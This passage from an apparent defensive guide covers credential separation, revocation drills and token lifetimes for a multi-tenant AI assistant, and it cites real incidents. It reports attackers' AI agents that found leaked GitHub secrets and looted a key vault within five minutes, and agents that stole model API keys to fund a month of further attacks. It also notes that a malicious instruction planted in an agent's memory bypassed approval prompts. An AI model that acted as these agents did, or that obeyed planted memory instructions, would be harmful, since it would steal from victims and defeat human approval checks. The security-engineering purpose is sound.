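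Such keys can stay valid for years. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by the secret-scanning company GitGuardian, reports that more than 64% of the leaked secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian also planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an AI agent access to it. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that had been deleted in the next commit.

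Composio says it has since redesigned parts of its system. O'Leary explains that it now stores only a hash of each customer's API key. A thief couldn't use a hash as a key, so a cache of hashes would have been far less useful to an attacker than the one in May. Composio can't store only a hash of a customer's GitHub token because it has to present the original token to GitHub, but its API no longer returns such tokens to anyone. An outside firm tested the web application and APIs, and O'Leary reports that Composio fixed every serious problem the firm found.

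### The order of an emergency response

Suppose an attacker takes control of the runtime process that handles the furniture shop's email. The company should first save a copy of its logs, then:

1. **Stop issuing credentials.** The authorization server, the broker and the key service refuse all requests from "furniture-shop/email", and an administrator removes its entry from the SPIRE server. Otherwise, the attacker could get new tokens while staff were cancelling the old ones.
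2. **Revoke at the provider.** Staff ask the shop's mail provider to cancel the mailbox token and its refresh token. The shop's payment key can stay in use because only the broker has it.
3. **Rotate the parent key.** The attacker may have the shop's email key, so the company replaces it and the three keys below it.
4. **Reissue.** The company starts a clean copy of the runtime and installs a new verification key in the connector. The shop's manager approves the mailbox connection again.
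5. **Search the logs.** Staff look for what the attacker read and did, and for any new keys, accounts or permissions.

The last step matters because an attacker may have prepared another way in. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* describes an attack in which the intruder added credentials to an application and gave it the global administrator role. Revoking only the stolen credential would have left the new ones working.

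Separation makes every step smaller:

| Step | One account and one key for everything | The company's separated system |
|---|---|---|
| Stop issuing | Support stops for 50 tenants | Email support stops for the furniture shop |
| Revoke | An account that 350 connections depend on | One mailbox connection |
| Rotate | The key that protects every tenant's data | Four keys, and the data keys for the shop's email conversations |
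| Reissue | All 350 connections | One mailbox connection and one connector |
| Search logs | Everything done under the account's name | Actions by "furniture-shop/email" |

If the attacker controls the whole machine, the company has to repeat these steps for every tenant on it.

In October 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, was about to shut down, and may have taken users' model-provider keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports advice from the security firm Safeguard to create new keys first, then revoke the old ones and check that they no longer work. This order avoids an outage but gives a thief more time, so it suits planned replacements and keys that nobody appears to have misused. During an attack, the company should revoke first, which is easier if only one shop loses email support.

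Staff can also miss a credential. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how malicious code ran on the company's build machines on 11 May and leaked credentials. Grafana believed it had replaced them all but had missed one. Sixty hours later someone used that credential to make a malicious change to Grafana's code, then copied all its repositories and demanded a ransom. After confirming the break-in, Grafana took about 30 hours to replace or suspend every credential the attacker might have reached.

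Microsoft may have made a similar mistake. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, the company apparently failed to replace secrets that attackers had used in mid-May, and the same secrets later helped compromise 73 repositories.

### How to rehearse

Every few months, the company can cancel a working credential for one tenant, after agreeing a time with that tenant. For the furniture shop's payment key, the drill might go like this:

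1. Confirm that the current key works with a harmless request, such as looking up a past refund.
2. Have someone who didn't set up the key revoke it, using only the instructions in the inventory.
3. Send the same request with the old key. The payment service should return an authentication error.
4. Issue a new key and send the request again. It should succeed.
5. Check that nothing has stopped working at the other 49 tenants.

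The first step is needed to interpret the third, because if someone had saved the wrong copy of the key, it would fail whether or not the revocation worked. An unexpected failure in the last step reveals a dependency that the inventory missed, and it is better to find it in a rehearsal than during an attack.

Staff should time the drill. If revocation takes 25 minutes because only one engineer can log in to the payment dashboard, the company can give a second person access. It should also rehearse losing the broker, which would require replacing the credentials of all 50 tenants at once. It is enough to do most of this rehearsal on paper and actually replace the credentials of a few tenants.

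### Token lifetimes and a five-minute attack

If a program renews its token only when the token expires, a thief who steals it at a random moment gets, on average, half its lifetime. A 60-minute token would last the thief 30 minutes. The chance that an attack can finish before the token expires depends on how long the attack takes:

```
average time left              = L / 2
chance that an attack finishes = 1 − d / L
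```

Here L is the token's lifetime and d is the length of the attack, which must be shorter than L. For an attack that takes five minutes:

| Token lifetime | Average time left | Chance that the attack finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 99.7% |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% |

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a recent intrusion that was this fast. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out security tests, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The agents then used those applications to act inside the organisations that owned them. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) dates the start of the activity to 28 October.

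In the fastest case, Help Net Security reports, an agent found an application's client secret, a long-lived password, on GitHub and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service. Its first requests to a key vault, which stores passwords and keys, failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's API. The agent corrected this in about 28 seconds. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from the vault.

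Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was one case, not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general, without naming ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that attackers using ARTEX in another campaign took up to three hours to get privileged access.

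Short-lived tokens would not have stopped the five-minute attack, because the agent had the client secret and could keep requesting new ones. The victim would have had to revoke the secret within minutes, or use a workload identity instead of a secret. Narrower permissions could also have kept the application out of the vault.

A second Microsoft investigation found the same weakness. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who controlled two applications' identities in a victim's cloud account. Microsoft's service issued five tokens to one of them, and the attacker used that identity to attempt more than 100 storage account deletions in about seven minutes. Most of the targeted accounts were lost, but locks on some resources blocked other deletions even though the tokens were valid.

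At that rate, a thief with two and a half minutes left on a token could still attempt about 35 deletions, so limiting the number of actions would help more than slightly shortening the token's lifetime. For example, the refund server could allow the furniture shop's email channel no more than ten refunds an hour without staff approval.

Short token lifetimes work well against attackers who are slow to use what they steal. In Grafana's case, 60 hours passed between the leak and the first malicious change, so a one-hour token would have been useless by then, provided the attacker couldn't renew it. Short lifetimes also make copies of tokens in old logs and backups useless. They don't help if the attacker acts immediately, holds a refresh token or client secret, or controls the program that requests the tokens. They also don't help against a customer who tricks the model, because that customer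 doesn't need to steal a token.

To stop a fast attack, the company has to detect it and revoke credentials automatically. ARTEX is easier to detect because it sends bursts of varied requests and retries rapidly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in the same Help Net Security article that such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. The company's own checks can also serve as alarms. In normal operation, the runtime never sends a ticket token to the refund server, so even one such request outside a scheduled test is a good reason to suspend the identity that sent it.

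Decoy credentials are another useful alarm. Staff can put a fake customer-records key in an old ticket and raise an alert if anyone tries to use it. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, agents running on ARTEX spent about a month stealing model API keys from AI applications and using them to pay for further thefts. The agents sent some requests to Amazon's decoy systems, and those requests contained records of the whole campaign. The operators had told the agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach.

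### What fine separation costs

Shorter tokens make the assistant more dependent on the authorization server. If the runtime waits until a ten-minute token expires before renewing it, even a brief failure of that server will interrupt some requests. Renewing each token halfway through its lifetime avoids this, but it means that a thief who steals the current token gets longer to use it:

| Token lifetime | Server failure the assistant can survive | Average time left on a stolen current token |
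|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |

The company could use ten-minute tokens for refunds and 60-minute tokens for looking up a single order. Customers could then still ask about deliveries if the authorization server failed for half an hour. Even if all 600 combinations of tenant, channel and tool used ten-minute tokens renewed every five minutes, the server would issue only two tokens a second.

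Fine separation can also produce too many approval requests. If the furniture shop's manager had to approve every pairing of channel and tool every 90 days, she would see 12 approval pages each time, or about 48 a year, and might soon stop reading them. Microsoft reports that its testers saw people ignore approval prompts for AI agents, and that a malicious instruction stored in an agent's memory could bypass the prompts.

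Approvals can be broader than tokens, however. The manager can approve one page listing what each channel may do, and the authorization server can issue separate tokens within those limits. She should see another request only when the company wants to add to the list.

More credentials also mean more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose staff replace credentials by hand and have a 0.5% chance of missing each one. If an attack requires them to replace the credentials for all 350 connections, they have an 83% chance of missing at least one. If the attack affects only the furniture shop's seven connections, the chance is about 3%. Separation reduces this risk when a break-in stays within one tenant. But if someone breaks into a shared broker, the company has to replace every credential, and having more of them makes a miss more likely.

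Derived keys add little to this work because software can produce new versions. Payment keys and mailbox tokens take more effort, since each provider has its own revocation procedure and some require a manager to log in. The company should automate these revocations first.

These burdens have to be weighed against those of cleaning up after an attack. After its break-in, Grafana stopped all non-critical code changes for about eight days and audited 280 GitHub applications. Work on each repository resumed only after staff had reviewed the repository and moved it to a broker that issues narrow, short-lived credentials. CISA took its entire development environment offline. Introducing the same measures before an attack is less disruptive, because the company can choose the order and keep its services running.

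### Where a small deployment can stop

Most of this machinery would be excessive for a single furniture shop that runs its own assistant with web chat and two tools, one for looking up orders and one for opening tickets. It has one tenant and one channel, so there are only two combinations to separate. The shop can reasonably stop after it has:

- created a separate credential for each tool, with the narrowest scope the service offers
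- stored those credentials outside the model's context and the agent's files
- set a spending limit on the model API key
- written down how to revoke each credential, and tried it once

The shop can then test the separation with two permitted requests and two forbidden ones, which present each tool's credential to the other tool. It doesn't need a key hierarchy, its own authorization server or separate runtimes. A hosted broker may be safer than one the shop writes itself, but the Composio breach is a reason to check how that broker revokes credentials.

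The shop should add more protection when the assistant's job changes. If the assistant starts paying refunds, the shop needs a separate payment credential and a refund limit the model can't change. If it starts serving a second business, that business needs its own credentials from the first day, because separating them later would mean replacing credentials that both businesses already depend on.

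For most tools, the company with 50 tenants can reasonably stop at the 200 credentials that separate every tenant and tool. Dividing them again by channel would add 400 more. Dividing by channel is worthwhile for payments, where staff may want to stop refunds on one channel only. For a tool that only looks up one order, the company would probably cancel all three channels' credentials together.
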